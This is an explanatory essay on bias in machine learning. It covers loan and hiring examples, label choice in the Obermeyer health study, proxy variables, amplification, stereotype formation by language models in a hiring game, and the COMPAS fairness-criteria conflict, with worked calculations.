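# Can bias in machine learning models be reasoned about systematically and encoded into algorithms?

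## What does it mean to call a model biased?

In machine learning, computer programs called models get their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Banks use models to judge loan applications, doctors use them in diagnosis, and child-protection agencies use them to decide which families to investigate. Some models work less well for some groups of people than for others. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) gives the example of face recognition software that performs worse on faces with darker skin or feminine features, and worse still on faces with both.

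To remove bias of this kind, someone must first say coherently what the bias is and why it is wrong. Someone, often a different person, must then turn that judgement into a rule that a computer can follow while it builds the model. Both steps depend on how models learn and on which meaning of "bias" is intended, since people in the field use the word for three different things.

### How a model learns from examples

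Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and has records of past borrowers. Each record contains inputs, such as income and credit history, and a label, the recorded outcome the model has to predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. Learning from labeled records is called supervised learning. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an applicant's inputs and returns a score between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the chance of repayment.

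A loss function measures how wrong the scores are. One common choice is the squared difference between score and label. A score of 0.9 for a borrower who repaid costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the same score for a borrower who defaulted costs 0.81. Training is the search for parameters w that make the average loss over all N records small:

L(w) = (1/N) × Σ (score of borrower i − label of borrower i)²

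Most large models are trained by gradient descent. The computer works out how fast the average loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the slope for one parameter is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, that parameter falls by 0.02. The computer repeats this many thousands of times. Minimising average error is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or more plainly "ordinary training". Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* that ERM has guarantees only when the cases a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. The formula also doesn't distinguish between groups of people, and a large error on a small group barely changes the average.

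A low loss on past records proves little by itself, because a model can memorise them. Developers therefore hold back some records as test data and measure the model on those. The bank also needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the standard result that if a bad loan and a lost customer cost the same, the rule with the fewest errors approves everyone whose chance of repaying, given their inputs, is above one half. If a bad loan costs more, the threshold rises.

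A deep network is a model made of many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The developer chooses the raw inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, but training determines what the layers extract from them. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) counts this "representation learning" among the few things that set deep networks apart from other models. Representation learning makes bias harder to find because there is no list of the traits the network relies on. Many deep networks are also overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly.

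### A thousand loan applicants

Take 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. What separates the groups is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. In group A, 300 people would repay a loan; in group B, 150 would. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome in question, is therefore 60% in A and 30% in B. (The example simply stipulates who would repay. A real bank never finds out about the people it turns away.)

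Now suppose a model approves 300 applicants from group A and 125 from group B, as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 240 | 90 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 60 | 60 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives) | 60 | 35 |
| Would not repay, refused (true negatives) | 140 | 315 |

The true positive rate is the model's approval rate among people who would repay, which is 80% in group A (240 of 300) and 60% in group B (90 of 150). The false positive rate is its approval rate among people who would not repay, which is 30% in A (60 of 200) and 10% in B (35 of 350). The overall error rate is the share of all people whom the model wrongly approves or rejects, which is 24% in A and 19% in B.

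The model makes fewer mistakes about group B, but it rejects 40% of creditworthy people in that group, compared with 20% in the other group. It also lends to far fewer people in B who would default. Those it rejects avoid a debt they couldn't repay, but they also don't get the money. Whether the model is biased against B depends on how we define "bias".

### Three senses of the word

In statistics, bias is an estimate's average value minus the true value. If the bank's method for estimating group B's repayment rate gave 25% on average over many samples, when the true rate is 30%, the method would have a bias of −5 percentage points. The term implies no moral judgment and also applies to measuring instruments such as thermometers.

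Inductive bias is a learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others. Every learner needs one because, as Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) explain in *Bias in Machine Learning*, infinitely many functions fit any given set of records exactly and most of them are useless on new cases, so a learner has to search within some restricted family. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, illustrate such a restriction with a learner that can only draw straight lines, y = Ax + B. Two points are enough for it to find the true relationship if that relationship is a straight line, but no amount of data will make it accurate if the relationship is y = x².

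Deep networks have a softer kind of inductive bias. They can represent an enormous range of functions, and many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, but training reaches some of these settings more readily than others. The review *Deep learning* (2021) offers this as a working hypothesis for why such networks predict well despite fitting every record. In Wilson's account, the preference is for simpler solutions that agree with the data, and other kinds of model can have it too.

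Inductive bias and statistical bias are easy to confuse because the first affects the second. Peter Turney's *How to Shift Bias* analyses a learner that guesses a yes-or-no value. Noise makes its guess wrong with probability p, and a built-in preference of strength s pulls it towards a fixed answer. The size of the statistical bias is (1 − s)p if the preferred answer is right and (1 − s)p + s if it is wrong. A strong preference can therefore greatly reduce statistical bias or greatly increase it. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.5, for example, the size is 0.05 if the preferred answer is right and 0.55 if it is wrong.

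When newspapers and courts call a model biased, they mean social bias, a systematic difference in how the model treats groups of people that is wrong by some stated standard. A model can have social bias without the other kinds of bias. For example, a model could estimate every loan applicant's chance of repayment with no statistical bias and still be socially biased if those chances reflect an injustice that the bank ought not to pass on.

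A trained model can be socially biased even if the general learning algorithm that produced it had no social bias before receiving data. Bridewell and colleagues argue that some computer scientists confuse the learning algorithm with the trained model, which is used to decide on loans, when they deny that algorithms can be biased. They cite Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2020 that learning algorithms are complex formulas and can no more be racist or sexist than y = ax + b can. Many AI researchers also believe that people are algorithms, and the two beliefs together imply the absurd conclusion that people cannot be biased.

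### Bias needs a standard

Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias, in its most neutral sense, as systematic deviation from some norm or standard. The same model can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In their example, a model that predicts which students will succeed could be unbiased at one university and biased at another with different goals. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* similarly argues that an SAT score can be a biased measure of something else, such as promise as a student, but not of how well someone takes the SAT.

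Counting errors can therefore miss social bias. An error is a mismatch between prediction and label, so counting errors means treating the label as the truth. Suppose the labels in the bank's records were past loan officers' decisions instead of repayments, and the officers were prejudiced. A model with identical error rates in both groups would then be, as Hellström and colleagues put it, no more and no less biased than the world it copied. They argue that judging the model itself requires a notion of "the world as it should be" alongside the world as it is.

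In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, and an image search for "CEO" returned mostly pictures of men. The results described the world roughly accurately. Google reportedly changed them to include more women, which means it chose a standard other than accurate description. Whether a model should reproduce a prejudice also depends on the model's purpose. It should if it is meant to forecast what a prejudiced bank will decide, but not if it is meant to advise the bank.

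Unequal treatment is not enough to show social bias either, since a lending model's purpose is to tell applicants apart. Hellström and colleagues observe that refusing people with very low incomes and refusing people of a certain ethnicity are technically the same operation. The only difference is a social judgement about which characteristics a lender may use.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not work

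Removing the protected attribute from a model's inputs, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, fails to prevent bias because other inputs can be proxies, which carry information about the attribute without recording it directly. The policy is easy to state and check, and it is compulsory in American lending. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford MSE 125, notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars protected attributes as inputs to credit scores.

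In the loan example, suppose that 450 members of group A live in the north of the city and 50 in the south, that group B is split the other way round, and that within each group people in both districts repay equally often. The bank deletes the group column and trains a model on postcode alone. In the north, 285 of 500 residents would repay (270 from A and 15 from B), so the model gives everyone there a score of 57%. In the south, 165 of 500 would repay, so everyone there gets 33%. With a threshold of one half, the bank approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south, which means it approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. A model trained only on the group column would have approved all of A and none of B, so deleting the column changed little. Of the 150 people in B who would repay, 135 are refused because they live in the south.

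This result would be weaker if the bank also knew each applicant's income and payment history, because postcode would then add less to the prediction. But adding inputs also adds proxies, and even weak ones can reveal a protected attribute when combined. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where one website visit barely helps predict a person's sex, but hundreds together predict it well. If two groups are equal in size, and the inputs are independent and normally distributed with group averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, one input identifies a person's group correctly 54% of the time, 100 inputs 84%, and 400 inputs 98%. With enough inputs, a model that gains accuracy from the protected attribute can therefore infer it from the other inputs after it is removed.

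Stanford MSE 125 reports a simulation of 5,000 people that compares a model using the protected attribute with one that lacked both the attribute and an input measuring ability to repay, and so had to work from a proxy alone. The gap between the two groups' average scores was 0.105 with the first model and 0.147 with the second. Removing only the attribute gives a gap of about 0.04, calculated from the simulation's equations, so the widening comes from also removing the legitimate information about ability to repay.

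A bank could go further and delete the proxies too. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes this as common practice among lenders, who worry about postcodes, surnames and occupations. It is hard to say how much information about a group makes an input a proxy. Average correlations can mislead, because a surname that only a few members of a group bear correlates weakly with membership overall but still identifies those few with certainty. Fixed cut-offs on the probability of membership also mislead. Suppose a lender flags an input only when some value of it makes group membership 95% certain. For a group that makes up half the population, that value must be 19 times as common among members as among others. For a group that makes up 3%, it must be about 614 times as common, so the rule protects small groups least. Sharma proposes setting the cut-off on this ratio instead of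 the probability. In the loan example, living in the south is nine times as common in group B as in group A, and the lender would still have to decide whether that ratio is too high.

Many proxies are also relevant to the decision, so deleting them removes useful information. The length of a credit history, for example, helps predict repayment but also reveals age. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who concluded that withholding such inputs often removes criteria with "demonstrable and justifiable relevance to the decision at hand". In medicine, withholding them can directly harm patients, because the right drug sometimes differs between groups.

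### Specifying what the model should do

Unawareness restricts a model's inputs. The alternative is to write a specification, which is a precise statement of a property that the model's outputs must have, whether or not the training data exhibit it. Chongli Qin, then a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, called this approach "specification-driven" machine learning in a 2020 talk, *Ensuring safety and consistency in the age of machine learning*. For example, a weather model should obey the laws of physics, and the colour of a handwritten digit should not change which digit a model identifies.

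Qin's example of social bias was a model that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. The specification was that skin tone should not affect the answer. During training, an image generator altered each photograph in ways that should not change the correct answer. The computer searched for the alteration that most damaged the model's answer, and the model then trained on that altered photograph with the original label. She reported that this cut the difference in accuracy between two skin-tone groups from 33% to 3.8%. The paper on the method, by Gowal and colleagues, gives the smile detector's overall accuracy, which rose from 90.2% to 92.3%, but not its accuracy by skin tone.

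Following Hellström and colleagues, we can think of a specification as an inductive bias that the developer chooses to add in order to reduce a social bias. Ordinary training searches a family of functions for the one with the least error. A requirement such as equal error rates excludes every function in the family that violates it, so training searches only the rest.

When an audience member asked what her team used for fairness, Qin answered that fairness has many metrics and is hard to define. Her team therefore assumed a definition "from someone who knows more about this topic" and tried to satisfy it. This division of labour is candid and sensible up to a point, since being good at training networks doesn't make someone an authority on justice. But it also means that the method starts only after the first step, defining fairness, is done. The Gradient makes the more general complaint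 that the literature is full of corrections that could "debias" an algorithm, many of which rest on no explicit theory of what bias is.

The gap is hard to see in the smile example because nobody thinks that skin tone bears on whether a person is smiling. But Gowal and colleagues concede that we do not always know which variations should affect the label. In the loan example, this is unclear from the start, because income predicts repayment but group B's lower income may itself result from past discrimination. An engineer cannot determine from the loss function whether the model should be allowed to use income.

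## Where does bias in a trained model come from?

Two models can show the same gap between groups for different reasons, so a remedy that works on one may not work on the other. Social bias can enter when developers choose a label, collect records, train the model or put it to use.

### The wrong label

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial models to find the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that these models score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used model with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outsiders, they had the model's inputs, label and scores, as well as data on the patients'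 later health. The model did not use race as an input. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5% in the simulation.

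The bias came from the label the developer had trained the model to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. To explain this gap, the authors point to barriers such as transport and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

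To test this explanation, the team trained three new models in the same way on different labels, again without race. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
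| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share. That increase is a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the simulated 46.5%, because the simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient would turn out to be. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label combining health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

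Doctors' review corrected little of the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that would have been expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

A developer can detect a wrong label by comparing the model's scores with a second measure that is closer to what people care about. Testing against the original label will not reveal the problem, as this model passed that test. The remedy is a better label, which Obermeyer and colleagues stress requires no new statistical technique. Choosing one means deciding what the programme is for, and predicting cost was a reasonable choice for a programme meant partly to save money.

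### Past decisions recorded as truth

Some labels record what an institution did rather than what the developer wants to know about the person. Obermeyer and colleagues give two examples. Policing models predict recorded crime, which reflects where police look, and hiring models predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings.

Suppose 100 drug offences take place in each of two districts. Police patrol the first district twice as heavily, so they record 40 offences there and 20 in the second. A model trained on these records will predict twice as many drug offences in the first district. If police then move more patrols there, next year's records will show an even wider gap, and the model will appear to have been right.

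Held-back test data contain the same distortion, so detecting it requires a measure that does not depend on the earlier decisions. For drug offences, that could be an anonymous survey of residents. A bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. It would lose money on some of these loans, and some borrowers would be left in debt. The results would provide evidence of any bias and better labels for the next model.

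### Unrepresentative samples

Training data can be correctly labeled and still come from the wrong mix of people. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) cites a pneumonia detector that worked only on X-rays from certain hospitals.

A small calculation shows why ordinary training neglects a small group. Suppose a one-unit rise in some input raises the outcome by one unit in group A and has no effect in group B, and the model must use a single weight w for everyone. If group A supplies a share p of the records, the average squared error is proportional to

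p(w − 1)² + (1 − p)w²

which is smallest at w = p. When 95% of the records come from A, the error is 0.0025 for A and 0.9025 for B. With equal numbers from each group it is 0.25 for both. Balancing the records therefore helps B a great deal, but it makes A's error 100 times larger. A model that can give each group its own weight avoids this conflict, provided it has enough records from B to estimate B's weight well.

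Reporting test results separately for each group will expose the gap. To find out whether the sample causes it, a developer can add records from the group with the higher error and retrain. If that group's error falls, the remedy is to collect more of its data. If it doesn't, the cause may be a wrong label, missing inputs or the way the model learns.

### Shortcuts learned in training

Deep networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. This can produce social bias when group membership, or a proxy for it, is a simple pattern that predicts the label fairly well.

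*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple model mathematically. The data form two groups, each a cloud of points around its own centre. In one case the groups are equally large and equally spread out, and the same rule determines the correct label in both. However, one label is more common in the first group and the other in the second, so group membership alone predicts 90% of labels correctly. A model trained by gradient descent relies on group membership first and only later learns the true rule.

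The reason is that each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the size of the error times the size of the input. Weights attached to large differences in the data therefore move fastest, and here the largest difference is the distance between the groups. The times needed to learn the two patterns are roughly

- group membership: 1 / (η(v + Δ))
- the true rule: 1 / (ηΔ)

where η is the learning rate, v is the squared distance of each group's centre from the midpoint between them, and Δ is the spread within each group. With the authors' values (η = 0.5, v = 16, Δ = 0.1), these times are 0.12 and 20, so the model learns the shortcut about 160 times faster.

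If training stops in between, the model misclassifies the 10% of people whose labels are unusual for their group. In lending, these would include creditworthy members of a group in which most people default. Measuring accuracy on only those people reveals the shortcut, and in this setting training for longer corrects it.

When the groups differ in size and variance, the group that the model does better on can change during training. In one example, the first group makes up 75% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, while the second makes up 25% and has a variance of 0.5. The model does better first on the larger group, then on the more varied one, and finally on the larger one again. When learning is slow and the groups' rules are similar, the final advantage goes to the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation. In this example, the product is 0.75 × √0.1 = 0.24 for the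 first group and 0.25 × √0.5 = 0.18 for the second. Someone who measured bias only once, halfway through training, could be wrong about which group ends up with the advantage.

These results assume Gaussian clusters of data, a linear model, a very large number of inputs and a new example at every training step, so the model can't memorise anything. The paper also reports an experiment with a two-layer network trained on photographs of objects, split into a brighter and a darker group. The darker group needed more photographs to reach the same error. Even when 80% of the photographs came from the darker group, the network did better on the brighter group at first. The theory therefore held in a case outside its assumptions, and it gives a reason why equal numbers of records may not produce equal performance.

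### Amplification

A model can also exaggerate a pattern in its data. In a 2017 experiment, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained a model to identify the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training images but 84% in the model's predictions.

Minimising errors can amplify bias on its own. Suppose half of the pictures clearly show the cook's sex and the other half give no clue. For every unclear picture, the best guess is "woman", which is right 67% of the time. The model then labels 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5% of cooks as women. This calculation is idealised, and its closeness to Zhao's figure is partly luck. If the model instead guessed "woman" for a random 67% of the unclear pictures, its totals would match the data, but it would be right on only 56% of those pictures. Comparing each group's share of the predictions with its share of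 the labels reveals this kind of amplification, but correcting it reduces accuracy somewhat.

Subramonian and colleagues study a different kind, in which training enlarges the gap in error between groups. They compare two gaps. The first comes from training a separate model for each group, and shows how much harder one group is to predict. The second comes from training one model on everybody. Amplification is the second gap divided by the first:

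amplification = (error gap with one shared model) / (error gap with separate models)

For example, if separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.12, and a shared model has errors of 0.09 and 0.15, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.06, so amplification is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3. A value above 1 means that sharing a model widens the gap.

The paper derives formulas for both gaps in a simplified neural network with a penalty on large parameters, assuming that inputs are normally distributed and that the numbers of inputs, records and parameters grow without limit in fixed proportions. Amplification can occur even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading shortcut. In one set of experiments, with three inputs for every four records, models with more parameters than records generally amplified the gap, and longer training amplified it further. Smaller models generally shrank it.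 With very short training or a strong penalty, the gap was about the same as with separate models, though the groups were not necessarily equal.

Sharing one model across groups can also help. The team trained an image-recognition network on red and green handwritten digits after corrupting 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green ones. When each colour had its own model, performance was much worse on green digits, but a shared model did about equally well on both colours because it could learn the shapes from the more accurately labelled red examples.

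*Bias in Motion* and this theory seem to support opposite advice about how long to train. The model in *Bias in Motion* trains on endless new data and eventually learns the true rule, while an overparameterised model trained on a fixed set of records can go on to fit their noise. A developer has to measure the gap at several model sizes and training lengths, and Subramonian and colleagues suggest choosing the settings that best balance it against overall error.

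### Bias from a model's own choices

A language model can absorb stereotypes from the text it is trained on. To test whether models would also form stereotypes about groups that do not exist, researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago gave them a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people (Wu, Liu et al., 2025, *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*). The study covered 15 models, according to *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026).

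Each game had 40 rounds. In every round the model saw a vacancy and four applicants, one each from the invented Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki peoples. It picked one, was told whether the hire had succeeded, and earned a point if so. The jobs fell into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model was not told this.

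The researchers measured segregation with an index that is 0 if each group holds all four types of job equally often and 2 if each group holds only one type. Random hiring scored 0.25, since 40 hires rarely spread evenly, and human players scored 0.84. The most advanced models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors, but all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

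The bias comes from too little exploration, which Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) had already studied in people in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, hiring another seems sensible, but the recruiter learns nothing about the other groups. With a 90% success rate, a recruiter who sticks with a group until someone fails will make ten hires from it on average, which is about the number of vacancies for each type of job in the whole game.

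The jobs each group ended up with varied between games, which suggests that most of the bias arose during play. The models averaged 0.52 on the paper's measure of this variation, while a model that assigned each group to one job type at random in every game would score about 0.75. The strongly segregating o3 scored 0.48, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.30 when answering without written reasoning. Those two may have had some initial associations with the names or their order.

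Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the game. Cutting the success rate to 10% reduced segregation, as expected if frequent failure forces a recruiter to try other groups. Adding details of age and education helped in a similar game about resettling refugees. Making the models' answers more random had little effect, and telling them to be fair worked only sometimes. The most reliable remedy was a bonus of 1/(1 + n) points for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. With it, almost every model segregated less than random hiring would. Wu and colleagues add that the bonus can reduce the number of successful hires if groups do differ in success rates, for instance because of unequal education.

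### Is bias only a data problem?

Engineers often summarise the causes of bias as "bias in, bias out", which is partly right. In the two theories of training, a shared model has no error gap between groups whose data follow exactly the same pattern, so training magnifies differences but does not create them. Obermeyer's team also removed most of the health model's bias by changing its label.

But the hospital's records already contained the information about illness. The developer's choice to predict cost caused the bias, and more cost records, or more accurate ones, would not have removed it. The theories also show that the same data can produce a wide or narrow gap, depending on the model's size and how long it is trained.

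Evidence from language models suggests that bias also comes from the later stages of training. Developers first train these models to predict text, then train them further to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examines hiring decisions by 29 models across 177 occupations. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones, and these effects were weak before the second stage and stronger after it. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that eight of ten models became less likely to call back older applicants after that stage. The second stage also uses data, but someone who inspected only the original text would miss the cause.

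The hiring game is the clearest counterexample, because its groups did not differ. The models' own choices determined which evidence they saw. Every way of filling the jobs, segregated or not, had the same expected score of 36 points out of 40, so the objective gave the models no reason to avoid segregation until the researchers added one.

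## Which definitions of fairness can be written as formulas, and can they all hold?

A developer who wants to close a gap between groups needs a target that a computer can check. The philosophy article *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven proposed criteria. All of them compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes for each group, so an outsider can test them without seeing inside the model. Most of the debate is about four criteria of this type, and in most real settings no model can satisfy all four.

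### Four ways to compare groups

G stands for a person's group, Y for the outcome (1 if the person would repay), D for the decision (1 if the bank approves) and S for the score. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the chance that the bank approves a person in group A.

- Demographic parity: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The bank approves both groups at the same rate.
- Equalized odds: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0. People who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do people who would default.
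- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). Approved applicants repay equally often in both groups.
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s. Of the people who score 0.7, 70% repay in each group.

The bank's original model fails the first three definitions. It approves 60% of group A and 25% of group B. Its true and false positive rates both differ between the groups, and 80% of approved applicants in A would repay, compared with 72% in B. Testing calibration would require the model's scores as well as its decisions.

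Demographic parity ignores the outcome, so prejudiced labels cannot distort the test. But a model that predicted repayment perfectly would fail the test, because it would approve 60% of A and 30% of B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. A lender can also satisfy demographic parity in bad faith. Suppose the bank approves the 300 creditworthy members of A and 300 members of B drawn at random. Approval rates are equal, but about 210 of the borrowers from B will default, which will seem to confirm any prejudice the bank already had against B.

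*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds partly to avoid penalising accuracy. A perfect model always satisfies this criterion, while a model that is accurate only for the majority does not. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only that true positive rates match across groups.

Calibrated scores can violate predictive parity, although the two definitions look similar. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, and every approved applicant in group A scores 0.9 while every approved applicant in group B scores 0.6, then 90% of the approved applicants in A repay but only 60% of those in B do.

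### Treating similar people similarly

All four criteria concern averages, so a model can satisfy any of them while treating two nearly identical applicants differently. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a rule about pairs of people, now known as individual fairness. Someone first assigns each pair of applicants i and j a distance d(i, j), which is near 0 if they are alike for the purposes of the loan and near 1 if they are very different. If M(i) is applicant i's chance of approval, every pair must satisfy

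|M(i) − M(j)| ≤ d(i, j)

Under this rule, if two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. The rule uses chances because a fixed cut-off would break it by giving a loan to one applicant and refusing another who may be almost identical. Finding the most profitable set of chances that obeys the rule is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A solution always exists because giving everybody the same chance satisfies the rule, whatever the distances are.

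Treating similar people similarly requires a measure of the distance between any two people, which is difficult to obtain. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to a suitable measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) reduces the burden by letting the training algorithm query the distances for a limited number of pairs. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it covers similar subpopulations from a chosen collection instead of every similar pair.

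Neither proposal settles which applicants count as similar. The choice of distance determines whether the bank may treat two applicants differently because of an income gap that past discrimination caused. Dwork and colleagues proved that their rule guarantees demographic parity only when the two groups as a whole lie close together under the chosen distance. A bank can therefore be fair to individuals by this definition and still approve very different shares of A and B.

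Under causal definitions, fairness depends on questions such as whether the decision would have changed if the person had belonged to another group. Answering these questions requires a model of cause and effect.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The group criteria became a public controversy through COMPAS, a program that Northpointe sold to American courts. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, with scores from 1 to 10. Its questionnaire covers topics such as past arrests, work, housing and drug use, but not race. In its May 2016 article *Machine Bias*, the investigative newsroom ProPublica accused the program of bias against Black defendants.

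ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives counts for people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Called higher risk, of those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
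| Called low risk, of those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, of those called higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Unlike in lending, a positive prediction here harms the person it describes. A false positive is a person whom the program marked as a danger but who was not arrested again. This mistake could lead a judge to deny them bail. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to be marked as a danger.

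Northpointe, now part of the equivant brand, responded using the definition in the last row. The company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that its predictions are about equally accurate for both races. Other researchers confirmed that the scores were roughly calibrated by race. So ProPublica was applying equalized odds, Northpointe was applying predictive parity, and both did their calculations correctly.

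ProPublica's second argument, repeated in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, was that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. This is weaker evidence than the table, because the adjustment left out the answers to COMPAS's questions about housing, work and friends.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had made a data-processing mistake that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the base rates and the last row of the table, but it hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the gap that ProPublica reported remains.

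Four groups of researchers, working separately, then looked for a formula that would satisfy both sides. In ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg recalled his team's first reaction, "We thought, can we fix it?" All four groups concluded that no such formula was possible. Statisticians had encountered the problem before, and *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* traces formal trade-offs of this kind to the 1970s.

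### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova's version of the result needs only a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, be the share of positive predictions that are correct. In lending, a share p of the group would repay and the bank approves a fraction TPR of them, so true positives make up p × TPR of the group. False positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is therefore

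PPV = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, which means that (1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a precision of 100%, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups.

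Suppose the bank builds a new model that satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. In group A it approves 240 people who would repay and 40 who would not. In group B it approves 120 who would repay and 70 who would not. The model fails demographic parity because it approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B. It also fails predictive parity because 85.7% of approved applicants in A repay, compared with 63.2% in B.

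To raise B's precision to 85.7% while still approving 120 creditworthy people, the bank must cut the number of bad loans in B from 70 to 20. B's false positive rate is then 20 out of 350, or 5.7%, compared with 20% in A. The bank could instead lower A's precision to 63.2%, but it would have to approve 140 people in A who would default, which would raise A's false positive rate to 70%. Either change violates equalized odds because the two groups' false positive rates are no longer equal.

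Under equalized odds, the gap in approval rates equals the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). In this example, that is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the difference between 56% and 38%. When base rates differ, the gap closes only if TPR equals FPR, which would mean that creditworthy applicants are no more likely to get a loan than other applicants.

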